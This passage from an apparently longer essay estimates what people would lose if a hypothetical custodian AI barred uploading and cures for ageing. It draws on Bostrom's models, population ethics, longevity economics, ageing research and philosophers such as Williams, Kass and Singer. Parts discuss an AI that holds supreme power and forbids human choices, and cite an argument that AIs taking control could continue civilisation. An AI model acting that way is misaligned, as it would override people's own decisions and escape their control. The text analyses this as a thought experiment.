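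*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the model on two other grounds. First, if there were hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth about 10^-20 of a near-best one, so improving the future would matter astronomically more than surviving. That conclusion is more extreme than MacAskill's own. Second, because no factor can fall below zero, the model can't represent futures that are worse than extinction. This omission matters when judging the ban, because a future in which anyone can create minds might contain a great deal of suffering as well as many excellent lives.

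### When extra lives count for less

On the person-affecting view, most of these numbers don't count as losses, because nearly all of the 10^54 life-years would belong to people who would not otherwise exist. The strict version of this view also excludes most people born under the ban. A custodian would change who meets whom and when they have children, so a girl born fifty years later would never have existed in the open future. On this view, the ban has not harmed her unless her life is worse than never existing.

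For the people alive when the ban begins, the lack of a cure for ageing could be the greatest loss, although it adds little to the count of life-years lost. Bostrom noted in 2002 that if a desirable future must include as many of the people then alive as possible, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be an existential disaster unless life extension or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) preserved those people. He left open whether to define "desirable" that way.

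Other views give weight to extra people, but less as their numbers grow. If, for illustration, value rises with the base-10 logarithm of the number of life-years, the three futures in the table score 18, 34 and 54. Biological humans on Earth would then preserve a third of the maximum value, and biological humans in space 63%, compared with 10^-36 and 10^-20 of it if value were proportional to life-years.

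A bounded view goes further by putting a ceiling on how much good there can be. If a happy civilisation in one solar system gets most of the way to the ceiling, a well-run custodianship might achieve most of the possible value, and adding 20 billion galaxies would improve it only slightly. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument holds only on a narrow range of bounded views. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over so small a range, value rises almost in a straight line, so twice as many happy humans would still be about twice as good. The ceiling supports the case for the ban only if it applies to the difference humanity makes.

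On some of those remaining views, the ban might be better than the open future. Suppose good and bad lives count separately, each up to its own limit, and one star system's worth of either kind is enough to reach more than half its limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that a civilisation filling every reachable star would lose more than half of its possible value if one star system's worth of its lives were bad. A small, carefully supervised human population could avoid that much misery far more easily than a free civilisation spread over billions of galaxies.

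Average utilitarianism also gives less weight to numbers, because it ranks outcomes by average well-being. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1, and compare raising them all to 2 with creating new people who have a welfare of 1.5. Adding new people would keep the average below 1.5 however many there were, so average utilitarians prefer raising everyone to 2. If they judged only the human population, the ban's effect on numbers would not matter directly, and they would ask only whether the ban lowered average well-being.

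But average utilitarians must also count everyone the choice doesn't affect, including past people, animals and any aliens. Suppose there are 10^15 such beings, each with a welfare of 0. Improving the lives of the ten billion people then gives an average of about 0.00002, while creating a trillion new people gives about 0.0015. Creating the new people is now better, because each new life raises the average by nearly the same small amount. Tarsney and Thomas prove that, when this background population is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks outcomes like a theory that adds up how far each life rises above a critical level, here the background population's average welfare.

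How large the background population must be depends on the choice being evaluated. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is at least substantially larger than the present human population, which is enough to make average utilitarians care much more about humanity's survival. It is not obviously enough to make them value 10^52 emulated lives (Bostrom's 10^54 life-years, divided into century-long lives) in proportion to their number. That would take a vastly larger background population, which probably requires a universe full of aliens.

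Someone unsure which of these views is right could average them. In one example, Moorhouse and MacAskill give equal weight to each of three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future on the one unbounded view and 0.8 on the two bounded views, so the average is a little over 0.5. But this method treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally important on every view, and they think better methods give the unbounded view more influence. Moral uncertainty therefore makes the loss from the ban look much smaller than Bostrom's ratios do, but how much smaller depends on how to compare the views, which nobody has settled.

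### Would the open future really be that large?

Bostrom's figures measure what resources could support, but free people might choose to have few children and make no copies of themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a larger society doesn't make its existing members better off, so most people may not want one. If common-sense utopia lasted for a billion years, it would contain 10^20 life-years, only a hundred times as many as Bostrom estimates for biological humans on Earth. If free people would choose that kind of future, the loss from barring uploading would be far smaller than 20 orders of magnitude.

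The figures also assume that humanity survives for a very long time. If the chance of extinction each century is *r*, humanity can expect to last about 1/*r* centuries. At a risk of one in a thousand, that is about 100,000 years. To expect to last a billion years, humanity would need a risk of about one in ten million per century.

A custodian might reduce the risk that far, while a free humanity might not. Suppose free humans face a 1% risk of extinction each century, and so last 10,000 years on average, while a custodian keeps the same number of people safe for a billion years. The ban would then produce 100,000 times as many life-years as freedom. This calculation puts numbers on Goertzel's case for a Nanny but drops his time limit.

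Longtermists answer that risk should fall once people live around many stars, because no single disaster could easily kill them all. Even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching that stage and then filling space with emulated minds would be worth 10^48 expected life-years, far more than the custodian could provide on Earth. This reply rests on a small chance of an enormous gain, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such reasoning can look fanatical. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

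### What if the custodian runs happy minds of its own?

The ban applies only to humans, so an AI that refuses to upload anyone might still fill billions of galaxies with digital minds it designed. Some utilitarians argue that such a future could be about as valuable as one full of uploaded humans. They point out that AIs that took control could continue civilisation, whereas an asteroid that sterilised the Earth would end it. They add that impartial utilitarians have no reason to prefer minds with human ancestors. On this view, treating the loss of human control as the loss of all future value is a form of speciesism.

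If they are right, the total view implies that the ban does almost no damage, whereas before it implied the loss of nearly everything. Our galaxy has hundreds of billions of stars, and if the other reachable galaxies are similar, there are more than 10^21 in all. If humans were confined to one star and the custodian made good use of the rest, the ban would waste less than one part in 10^21 of the available resources.

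Sceptics question whether the minds a custodian created would be worth much. Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a possible machine civilisation that is rich and capable but has no consciousness in it. If the custodian forbids uploading because it thinks uploads would not be conscious, it has little reason to create digital minds for their own sake. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that digital minds could be conscious but owned and used like software, which would leave them much worse off than they could have been. They think the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all the others, so a custodian that wasn't aiming for value would be unlikely to achieve much of it.

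On the total view, however, the custodian would not need to achieve much. If a billionth of its computing went to lives as good as those in Bostrom's estimate, and the rest did no harm, there would still be 10^45 good life-years, a hundred billion times as many as biological humans could have throughout reachable space. If its digital minds suffered instead, the harm could be just as large, and letting humans upload within one solar system would do almost nothing to offset it. So on the total view, what the custodian does with the rest of the universe matters far more than the ban.

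Many people would reject that conclusion. Some say they value human civilisation more than one made of AIs, and that an AI's future would probably leave out things they care about, such as friendship or beauty. Defenders of the utilitarian argument reply that humans disagree about values too, and that nobody has much evidence about what AIs would value. Those are reasons to be uncertain about the worth of an AI civilisation, but they don't show that it would be as good as a human one. On the person-affecting view, happy digital minds could not make up for the ban anyway, because creating them would do nothing for the humans who lost the chance to live longer or change themselves.

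## What would a ban on curing ageing cost the people it applies to?

A cure for ageing would hardly change how many years of life the future contains, but it would make an enormous difference to anyone who lived longer because of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered only the interests of people who already exist and modelled how soon they should want a superintelligent AI if it might cure ageing but might also kill everyone. The same model can be used to measure what they would lose under a ban, though he didn't build it for that purpose.

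### Forty years or 1,400

The model uses the mortality hazard, the chance per year that a living person dies. If the hazard stays at *m*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*mt*) and life expectancy is 1/*m*. Bostrom estimated that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. That gives a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a hazard of only 0.05% to 0.08%, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If medicine could keep everyone at 0.07%, people would live roughly 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

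Bostrom then supposed that launching the AI carries a risk *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, if *x* is below about 97%. The same numbers can be used to estimate the loss from the ban, though Bostrom did not make this calculation. People under the ban would get 40 of a possible 1,400 years, or about 3%, and extinction would take those 40 years too. Measured in years of life lost, the ban is therefore about 97% as bad as extinction for the people alive when it begins.

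The 3% figure makes life under the ban sound worse than it is. Everyone who has died at 80 also missed more than nine-tenths of a 1,400-year life, and few people think those lives were nearly worthless. The percentage also depends heavily on how long people could live without the ban. If their risk of death were a tenth of Bostrom's figure, life expectancy would be 14,000 years and people under the ban would get 0.3% of it, although their own lives would be as good as before. Some of Bostrom's readers complained that 1,400 was arbitrary. He had called it conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, and backup copies of minds might extend life much further.

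An estimate of 40 more years may be too low for people with a generous custodian, but ordinary cures might not add much. *Extracellular Matrix Dynamics as an Emerging yet Understudied Hallmark of Aging* cites a projection that eliminating cancer would lengthen the average life by about 2.2 years, because people who escape cancer soon get another disease of old age. Even if the custodian's medicine gave people 60 more years instead of 40, that would be only about 4% of 1,400 years.

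### If distant years count for less

Many people care less about later benefits. Bostrom included this pure time preference as a yearly discount rate *ρ*, which changes the value of a life from 1/*m* to 1/(*m* + *ρ*). At 3% a year, a life under the ban is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or 18.2 discounted years, and a life without ageing is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03), or 32.6. People under the ban would keep about 56% of the value, compared with 3% without discounting.

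The table applies the formula at each of Bostrom's discount rates. It also includes his case in which medicine adds only 20 years to the average person's remaining life. The percentages are calculated from his assumptions and are not his own results.

| Yearly discount rate | Value kept if people could otherwise live 1,400 more years | Value kept if they could otherwise live 60 more years |
|---|---|---|
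| 0% | 3% | 67% |
| 1.5% | 39% | 79% |
| 3% | 56% | 85% |
| 5% | 68% | 89% |

Without a discount, a year of life in the thirty-fourth century matters as much to you as next year. If you discount future years by 3% annually, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as a year now, and even an endless life is worth only 33 undiscounted years. Raising life expectancy from 1,400 to 14,000 years would therefore reduce the share of life's value that people keep under the ban only from 56% to 55%.

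Bostrom's hazards already account for the risk of dying first, so that risk can't justify the discount. A 20-year-old who discounts at 3% values a year of life at 80 at about a sixth of a year now, but will probably disagree when they reach 80. Discounting is easier to justify if a person's memories and aims change so much over a thousand years that little connects them to who they were, but there is no reason to expect that connection to fade by 3% a year. The 56% figure therefore reflects people's impatience more than how much they would lose.

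Extra years may also matter less to someone who already has many. Bostrom pointed out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. In one version of the model, he made the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. On that assumption, people under the ban keep about 7% of the value without discounting and 65% with a 3% discount. Diminishing returns therefore change the answer much less than the discount did.

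### Who would lose the most?

The old would lose more than the young from a ban on curing ageing. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) gives the remaining life expectancy of Americans at several ages. The last two columns of this table compare those figures with Bostrom's 1,400 years, treating each person's remaining years as a fixed number.

| Age | Years left without a cure | Share of 1,400 years | Share with a 3% discount |
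|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59.0 | 4.2% | 85% |
| 40 | 39.5 | 2.8% | 71% |
| 60 | 21.7 | 1.6% | 49% |
| 80 | 8.4 | 0.6% | 23% |

The 40-year-old keeps 71% here, compared with 56% in Bostrom's model, because a constant hazard makes people as likely to die next year as in any later year. In reality, most 40-year-olds can expect several decades of low risk first. If distant years count for less, the constant hazard therefore exaggerates what a typical 40-year-old would lose.

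The table also assumes that a cure would make old people young again. It might instead only stop them from ageing further. On the mortality curve that Scott and colleagues fitted to American data, an 80-year-old has about a 6% chance of dying each year. If that risk stayed constant, they would live about 16 more years on average instead of 8. A 60-year-old would live about 110 more years instead of 22. A ban on stopping ageing would therefore take only a few years from very old people, while a ban on rejuvenation would take far more.

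People could also die waiting for a cure if the custodian only withheld its help. If human researchers took 30 years to find one, slightly more than half of the people alive at the start would die before then, assuming Bostrom's 2.5% annual risk of death.

Bostrom expressed the harm of waiting as 170,000 deaths a day. That number includes deaths from causes such as accidents and infections, so a ban on curing ageing would not be responsible for all of them. The number can also change. If a custodian kept a steady population of eight billion who lived to 90 on average, about 240,000 people would die each day. If everyone instead had a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death, only about 15,000 would. But a steady population needs as many births as deaths, so a world without ageing would also have about 225,000 fewer births a day, which is a loss on the total view but not on the person-affecting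 view.

### What would people pay to age more slowly?

Economists can estimate the value of slower ageing from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,150 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $11.5 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. Scott and colleagues used $11.5 million as the average for Americans aged 25 to 65. They modelled how people divide their time between work and leisure and their money between spending and saving, then calculated how much more people would value the rest of their lives if they aged differently.

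They compared several kinds of improvement named after fictional characters, including the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who live on in ever worse health, and Peter Pan, who doesn't grow old. For a 40-year-old, one more year of life expectancy was worth about $199,000 if health went on declining as it does now, and about $334,000 if slower ageing improved health as well. Longer life and better health each make the other more valuable, because people enjoy extra years more when they are healthy and have longer to benefit from good health.

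Across the United States, slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy was worth $37.6 trillion, and adding ten years was worth $366.8 trillion. About a fifth of each total came from people not yet born. These are one-off sums that include all future benefits. Spread out at 2% interest, the gain from ten extra years was worth $7.2 trillion a year, about a third of American GDP in 2019. A later paper by Scott, Ashwin and colleagues, *International gains to achieving healthy longevity*, estimated that one extra year would be worth about 4% to 5% of GDP annually in a range of countries.

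The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. An earlier group had valued 2.2 extra years at $7.1 trillion for Americans over 51. When Scott and colleagues used similar discount rates, values of life and ages, their estimate for two years was still $21 trillion. They attributed the remaining gap to the earlier group's assumption that the improvement would arrive gradually.

The proportions in these estimates are useful even though prices would mean little in a world where a custodian supplied everything. For a 40-year-old, 30 extra years are worth about $7.8 million, based on adding up the paper's yearly values and estimating those it doesn't list. The rest of life without them is worth about $11.5 million, so a ban that took away those 30 years would leave this person with about 60% of the total value. The first extra year is worth $334,000 and the thirtieth $190,000, largely because people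 discount benefits that come later. Extending these estimates to 1,400 years would be a mistake, since they rest on how people with ordinary lifespans work, save and retire.

*The longevity dividend* (2026) gives a more general formula for the value of a longevity treatment:

value = *N* × *v* × ∫ e^(−*rt*) [*S*₁(*t*)*q*₁(*t*) − *S*₀(*t*)*q*₀(*t*)] d*t*

Here *N* is the number of people treated, *v* is the price of one healthy year and *r* is the discount rate. *S*(*t*) is the chance of being alive after *t* years, and *q*(*t*) is health on a scale from 0 to 1. The subscript 1 means with the treatment and 0 means without it. If everyone is fully healthy in both cases, Bostrom's hazards and a 3% discount rate make the integral 32.6 − 18.2, so each person would lose 14.4 discounted healthy years under the ban. This loss doesn't depend on *v*, and frailty in old age would make it larger.

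### Could anyone cure ageing?

Nobody can yet keep people at a 20-year-old's risk of death, and improvements in ordinary medicine are unlikely to do so. In 2024, the ageing researcher S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues studied countries where people live unusually long. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024), life expectancy in those countries rose between 1990 and 2019, but maximum lifespan did not. sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert* adds that the rise in life expectancy was slowing, and that Olshansky's team expected at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that in 1990 he and his colleagues had predicted such a slowdown.

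Olshansky's team concluded that radical life extension is unlikely this century unless people can greatly slow ageing itself. The ban forbids slowing ageing, so this conclusion doesn't mean that people would lose less under it. If the team is right, curing diseases one at a time will not make up for most of what the ban takes away.

Scientists can already slow ageing in mice. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) reports that 14 drugs or combinations, nine of which worked only in males, have lengthened mouse lives in a testing programme that repeats every experiment at three sites. Rapamycin, the best single drug, raised median lifespan by 23% in males and 26% in females. The largest gain was 29%, in males given rapamycin with acarbose. Many of the drugs worked even in middle-aged mice. Rapamycin also reduced age-related damage in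 organs such as the heart and liver, so it probably does more than prevent cancer.

A 29% gain in humans would raise American life expectancy from about 79 to 102. That is close to Bostrom's case of 20 extra years, in which people under the ban keep 67% of their possible years even without discounting. The gain may be smaller in humans. Severe food restriction lengthens the lives of many kinds of mice and rats, but it lengthened monkeys' lives in only one of two long studies. In a two-year human trial, people could not eat as little as the laboratory animals did, though eating modestly less improved their heart and metabolic health.

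Austad and colleagues think the search for drugs is slow partly because nobody can directly measure how fast an animal or person is ageing. Without such a measure, it could take decades to find out whether a drug makes people live longer. Austad's group has proposed 12 bodily changes that slow-ageing mice share, and wants researchers to look for similar signs in dogs, monkeys and humans.

The diabetes drug metformin shows how uncertain the human evidence is. Scott and colleagues used a study of 41,204 older diabetic men to estimate that taking metformin from age 75 would add 2.9 years to life expectancy at birth. They warned that large trials had yet to confirm the drug's effects and that people without diabetes might benefit less. In the mouse programme, adding metformin to rapamycin did not significantly improve on rapamycin alone.

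Partial reprogramming, a more ambitious approach, turns adult cells part of the way back to a younger state. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* (2025) lists reprogramming among the techniques that have lengthened animals' lives. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), whose authors include a specialist in cancer cell biology, expresses doubt that reprogramming could let people live as long as they like. It argues that the body is so complex and interconnected that inhibiting ageing without serious side effects would be extremely difficult.

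A permanent ban could deprive people of much more than the benefits of the first treatments, because those treatments could lead to better ones. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) discussed a debate in which the biologist David Sinclair said that medicine could extend human life only modestly, by perhaps 30%. The bioethicist Leon Kass replied that modest successes often lead to much larger ones, and de Grey agreed with Kass. Someone who gains 20 years of life could also benefit from treatments developed during those years. If treatments improve fast enough, people's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking as they get older, which is what "escape velocity" means. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough* argues that it would be foolish to bet against radical life extension this century, but concedes that treatments aimed at ageing itself are not yet in widespread clinical use.

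The estimate depends heavily on the chance of finding a cure. Suppose that without the ban, people alive today would have a 10% chance of an immediate cure giving them 1,400 years, and would otherwise live for 40. Their life expectancy would be 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, and the ban would leave them with 23% of it. With a 3% discount, it would leave them with 93%. So people alive today would lose a great deal from the ban even if a cure was unlikely, unless future years are discounted, in which case they would lose a lot only if a cure was fairly likely to arrive in time. People born centuries later would have a better chance of a cure, because researchers would have had much longer to find one.

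### Objections to Bostrom's numbers

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly counts their well-being rather than what they want. He thinks ordinary people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

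Bostrom had said in the paper that he was leaving the question of future generations for later work and was not recommending a policy. He told readers who raised similar objections that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. Häggström considers that kind of defence evasive, because Bostrom chose which question to publish on first.

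Häggström's objections are stronger against launching a dangerous AI than against using the same numbers to estimate what people would lose under the ban. People might refuse a 1% risk of apocalypse because they care about their grandchildren or humanity's survival, and still want a safe cure for ageing, so their refusal doesn't show that they would lose little under the ban. They would lose less if they didn't want very long lives even in good health. If building superintelligence requires the world's consent, forbidding everyone to cure ageing does too.

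Bostrom modelled a sudden fall in mortality before the AI's launch and found that it would justify a longer wait, especially for people with a low discount rate. Other readers first complained that he had ignored ways to live longer without superintelligence, then that he had never estimated how likely such a fall was. He gave no probability in his answer, but said that longevity medicine had progressed slowly and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also thought there was a fair chance that cryonics already preserves people well enough to revive them, although hardly anyone signs up for it.

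If people could live much longer without superintelligence, they would have less reason to rush to build it. But they would also lose more under the ban, because a custodian enforcing it would stop them from curing ageing even without superintelligence.

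## Would very long lives be good?

Any estimate of what people would lose from a ban on curing ageing assumes that the extra years would be worth having. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would not be. His essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its name from a play by Karel Čapek, in which Elina Makropulos drinks an elixir that stops her ageing at 37. After 300 more years she finds her life unbearably dull, refuses another dose and soon dies.

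Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct Williams's argument. Williams distinguished categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see your children grow up, from conditional desires, such as wanting oxygen. Categorical desires give you a reason to stay alive, while you have conditional desires only because you want to go on living. Williams argued that, given enough time, you will satisfy or lose interest in all your current categorical desires. You will then either have nothing to live for and be intolerably bored, or acquire new desires so unlike your present ones that you have no reason now to care about a life with those desires. He concluded that, either way, you have no reason now to want to live beyond that point.

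### Would people run out of things to want?

Some desires have no natural end. Someone who wants to read every novel will never finish, because people keep writing new ones. Even in 1,400 years, someone reading one a week would get through only about 73,000. The search for truth and the struggle for justice may be endless too. The philosopher Shelly Kagan replied that a desire can lose its appeal without being satisfied. Someone who had seen billions of great paintings could still find one they hadn't seen, but it wouldn't strike them as new.

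The philosopher John Martin Fischer answered that people need not get bored if their experiences are varied enough and well spread out. His paper "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (translated into Polish as *Dlaczego nieśmiertelność nie jest taka zła*) separates self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Climbing Everest may be worth doing only once. You will get sick of your favourite song if you play it on a loop, but not if you leave long enough between hearings. People in their seventies still enjoy meals and music they have enjoyed thousands of times, which supports Fischer, but nobody has lived long enough to show whether that enjoyment would last for centuries.

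A pleasant life might still lack anything to live for. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin distinguish self-focused desires, such as wanting to eat a warm biscuit, from other-focused ones, such as wanting your child to enjoy it. Other-focused desires may be harder to exhaust, since other people go on needing things and new people keep arriving. Thaddeus Metz argues that a boring life can still be meaningful. If Mother Teresa had been bored the whole time she cared for the sick, her life would still have been meaningful because she helped them.

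Forgetting might also reduce boredom. Christopher Belshaw pointed out that seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time is boring only if you remember the other nineteen. Roy Perrett found the idea of endlessly repeating and forgetting "nauseating", because in an infinite life you would already have reached each goal infinitely many times or would never reach it. That objection has little force against a finite life of 1,400 years. But Belshaw's defence depends on people having ordinary memories. Someone who stopped ageing and acquired a perfect memory might tire of things sooner, unless their enhanced mind could also enjoy things that an ordinary mind could not.

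### Would it still be you?

Pereira and Timmerman use a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan to support the other half of Williams's argument. In it, you are twenty and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty happy years, but it would also change your personality completely. You would love the music you now hate, lose touch with your closest friends and spend your life on projects that seem bizarre to you now. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Ben Bradley disagrees with that intuition because he thinks a stable character doesn't matter as long as you are still the person who gets the sixty years.

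McMahan's treatment works at once, whereas a person who lived for centuries would change gradually. Sophie-Grace Chappell compared a person's projects to the overlapping threads of a rope, none of which runs its whole length. Marya Schechtman had argued some years earlier that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. If you knew you would gradually become a political extremist, the slowness of the change might not reassure you.

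But David Benatar used growing up as a counterexample to Williams, much as Bostrom used it to defend enhancement. A six-year-old boy who dreams of playing professional football has none of the desires of the philosopher he will become, but it would still be terrible for him to die at that age. So a complete change of desires can't by itself remove all reason to go on living.

Caring less about your distant future self could still weaken the reason to want a very long life. Suppose you care half as much about your future self for every century that separates you. In Bostrom's model of life expectancy, that works like a discount rate of about 0.7% a year. A life without ageing is then worth about 131 undiscounted years and a life under the ban about 31, so people under the ban would still lose 76% of the value, compared with 97% without the discount.

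### A long life that you can end

Williams was writing about a life that never ends. A cure for ageing would not provide one, because people who didn't age could still die in accidents or be murdered. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin call this medical immortality, and distinguish it from true immortality, in which nothing can kill you. If people faced a constant risk of death and lived 1,400 years on average, half would die within 1,000 years, and fewer than one in a thousand would reach 10,000.

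A defender of Williams could reply that Elina was bored after only 300 years, but she is fictional, and her boredom may not be a result of living so long. According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks Williams's examples are not really about immortality. People can run out of things to live for at fifty, which is sad, but nobody takes it as a reason to stop everyone else from reaching sixty.

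Elina could also stop taking the elixir. Gorman argues that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living forever, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. You could find out only by living far longer than anyone has. This is a good reason to refuse an immortality you can never give up, but a much weaker reason to refuse a treatment you could take for two hundred years and then stop.

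First Things' *Extreme Prolongevity or the Dilemma of Vampires* (2009) doubts that people could use such an exit. It cites the bioethicist Leon Kass, who thinks that the slow decline into frailty loosens people's attachment to life and makes death easier to accept. Healthy people who didn't have to die might never be able to choose death. Some might live on for centuries in boredom because they were too frightened to die. That would be a real harm, and a custodian AI that cured ageing would have to help them. But fear of death already keeps some unhappy people alive, and others who go on living despite boredom may be right to prefer a boring life to death.

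### Kass and Jonas on what mortality is good for

Kass doubts the value of even twenty extra years of life, so pointing out that nobody would live forever doesn't answer him. In *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, published in First Things, he argued that a limited life benefits the person who lives it in four ways. In his view, mortality keeps people interested in life; professional tennis players, for example, might not enjoy playing 25% more games. It makes people serious, because knowing their time is limited pushes them to do something worthwhile, whereas Homer's immortal gods lead shallow and frivolous lives. It deepens their love of beautiful things that will not last. And it makes virtue possible, because only someone who can die can give their life for others.

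Kass made exceptions. He saw nothing good in the death of a child or a young adult, and he allowed that a longer life might be "simply a boon" for people with a strong desire to understand things. He also thought the best friendships could grow indefinitely. The last two are large exceptions, since learning and friendship are among the main things people live for.

The first benefit Leon Kass sees in mortality, that it keeps us interested in life, doesn't show that extra years would be bad. If 25% more tennis brings only 10% more enjoyment, that is still a gain, and a player who tires of tennis can take up something else. Kass also thinks mortality makes us take life seriously, but many deadlines don't depend on death. A father has only one year with his daughter at age six, however long he lives, and a researcher may need to publish before a rival does. Aaron Smuts worries that immortals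 would put everything off because they would lose nothing by waiting. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that medically immortal people, who could still die in accidents, could never be sure of another chance.

Kass's claim that "the immortals cannot be noble" is true only of immortals who can't be harmed. A woman who expects to live another thousand years and runs into a burning house to save a stranger risks far more than someone with forty years left. That might make fewer people willing to do it, so Kass could still be right that courage would become rarer.

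He is more persuasive about losing the fresh outlook of the young. He thought that most people, even in good health and secure positions, eventually stop being surprised, lose their anger at injustice and give up their nobler ambitions. The young bring back hope and boldness, he argued, and the old must make way for them. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) had made a similar argument earlier, in *Technology and Responsibility*. He argued that if people abolished death they would have to abolish birth too, and that no amount of experience could make up for the loss of people who see the world for the first time. He also suggested that people may need a fixed limit to make their days count, though he admitted his bias and said he was raising questions rather than reaching a conclusion.

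Nobody can yet tell how much of the staleness that Kass described comes from experience and how much from an ageing brain, because nobody has ever lived into old age with a young brain. If it comes mostly from the brain, a cure for ageing would also cure much of it. In *Old People Are People Too* (Cato Unbound, 2007), Aubrey de Grey found it bizarre that people who want to cure cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's hesitate to cure ageing, which he regards as the root cause of all three.

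Jonas later distinguished two meanings of mortality in a 1991 lecture, translated into Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade* (Jonas, 2009). He called it a burden that living things *can* die at any moment, and a blessing that they eventually *must*. He suggested that the burden brought value into the world, because an organism, unlike a stone, has to work to keep existing, and by doing so it affirms that its life is worth having. People cured of ageing could still die at any moment, so the burden is no reason for the ban. Jonas's earlier arguments about a fixed limit and about renewal do support the ban, although the renewal argument assumes that people who live longer will have to have fewer children.

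### Fewer people living longer

In 1991 Peter Singer used this trade-off to argue against developing a drug that slows ageing. If the world can support only a fixed number of people at a time, doubling everyone's lifespan halves the number of people who can ever be born.

The drug could make things worse overall. Suppose each year of an ordinary 80-year life is worth 10, and the drug adds another 80 years worth 8 each. Over 160 years, each place in the population can go either to two people with ordinary lives, worth 800 each and 1,600 together, or to one person with a long life, worth 1,440. The total is 10% lower with the drug, even though everyone who takes it has a life worth 80% more than an ordinary one.

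In a 2009 blog post for IEET, Blackford described the same paradox. At any given moment, people are happier on average in the society without the pill, but a typical person has a better life in the society with it. Singer concluded that people should not develop the pill, and Blackford disagreed.

The argument depends on the later years being worse, because when the number of people alive is fixed, the total falls only if the drug makes the average year worse. A drug that kept people young could make the average year better by removing the frailty at the end of an ordinary life. Suppose an ordinary life has 65 years worth 10 each and then 15 frail years worth 6 each. A 160-year life without frailty would have the same average if the years after 65 were worth about 8.7 each. The later years could therefore be about an eighth worse than the early ones without lowering the total. People would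 also lose friends and relatives half as often.

Singer's argument also counts a life that never begins as a loss, to be weighed against the years an existing person would gain. The total view accepts this, but the person-affecting view rejects it. In *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1000 Years* (2012), Singer later gave a reason to prefer fewer, longer lives, observing that only people who have been born can know what they lose by dying. He also thought that even a small chance of de Grey's being right made ageing research a better bet than some medical research that gets far more money.

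The fixed limit matters just as much. If people can settle other planets, or if the Earth is far from full, a longer life for one person doesn't have to prevent anyone else's.

### Crowding and entrenched power

Population growth in a world without ageing would depend mostly on how many children people had. If ageing stopped in a population where everyone had lived to 80 and births had equalled deaths, and the number of births each year stayed the same, the population would roughly double in a century and eventually level off at more than 17 times its original size. If births instead fell by a quarter every thirty years, which is roughly what happens when women have 1.5 children each, the population would be about 70% larger after a century. It would peak at just under twice its original size after more than two centuries, then shrink. But people who stayed fertile for centuries might have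 more children, and the population could then grow much faster.

Kass mentioned other social dangers, including blocked promotions, strained families and the old holding on to authority in government, business and the professions. Each person might gain from living longer but be worse off if everybody did. He gave no figures, but the effect on jobs could be large. If people take top positions at 50 and keep them until they die at 80, one position in thirty falls vacant each year. If nobody aged and people still kept their positions until they died, only about one in 1,400 would fall vacant each year. With ten-year terms, one in ten would fall vacant each year however long people lived. But term limits are harder to impose on dictators, or on informal authority such as a famous professor's influence over what younger colleagues dare to publish.

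### If an AI governs

A custodian AI could deal with several of these problems without forbidding a cure for ageing. Kass reported a worry that only the rich could afford one, but the AI could treat everybody. It could prevent crowding by giving people more room, or by offering the cure on condition that they have few children. No human dictator could hold supreme power for a thousand years, because the AI would already have it. The fear of rulers who never die is therefore an objection to the custodian itself, whether or not it lets people cure ageing.

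Elderly humans could still dominate science, art and family life. The custodian could give young people their own laboratories and theatres, but it could not easily make anyone take an interest in them. If it confined humanity to a small territory, it would also have to choose between longer lives and more births, so the arguments of Singer and Jonas would still apply.

The objections about boredom and seriousness might even become stronger, since the AI would already have removed war, hunger and most danger. But people differ in how easily they get bored, and those who dislike a very long life could let themselves age again. Kass thought people could not try conquering death for a while and then judge it. The AI could arrange something close to such a trial by letting some volunteers stop ageing and asking them two centuries later whether they were glad, but everyone it made wait for the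 answer would be dead by then.

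## How far could genes and drugs raise human intelligence?

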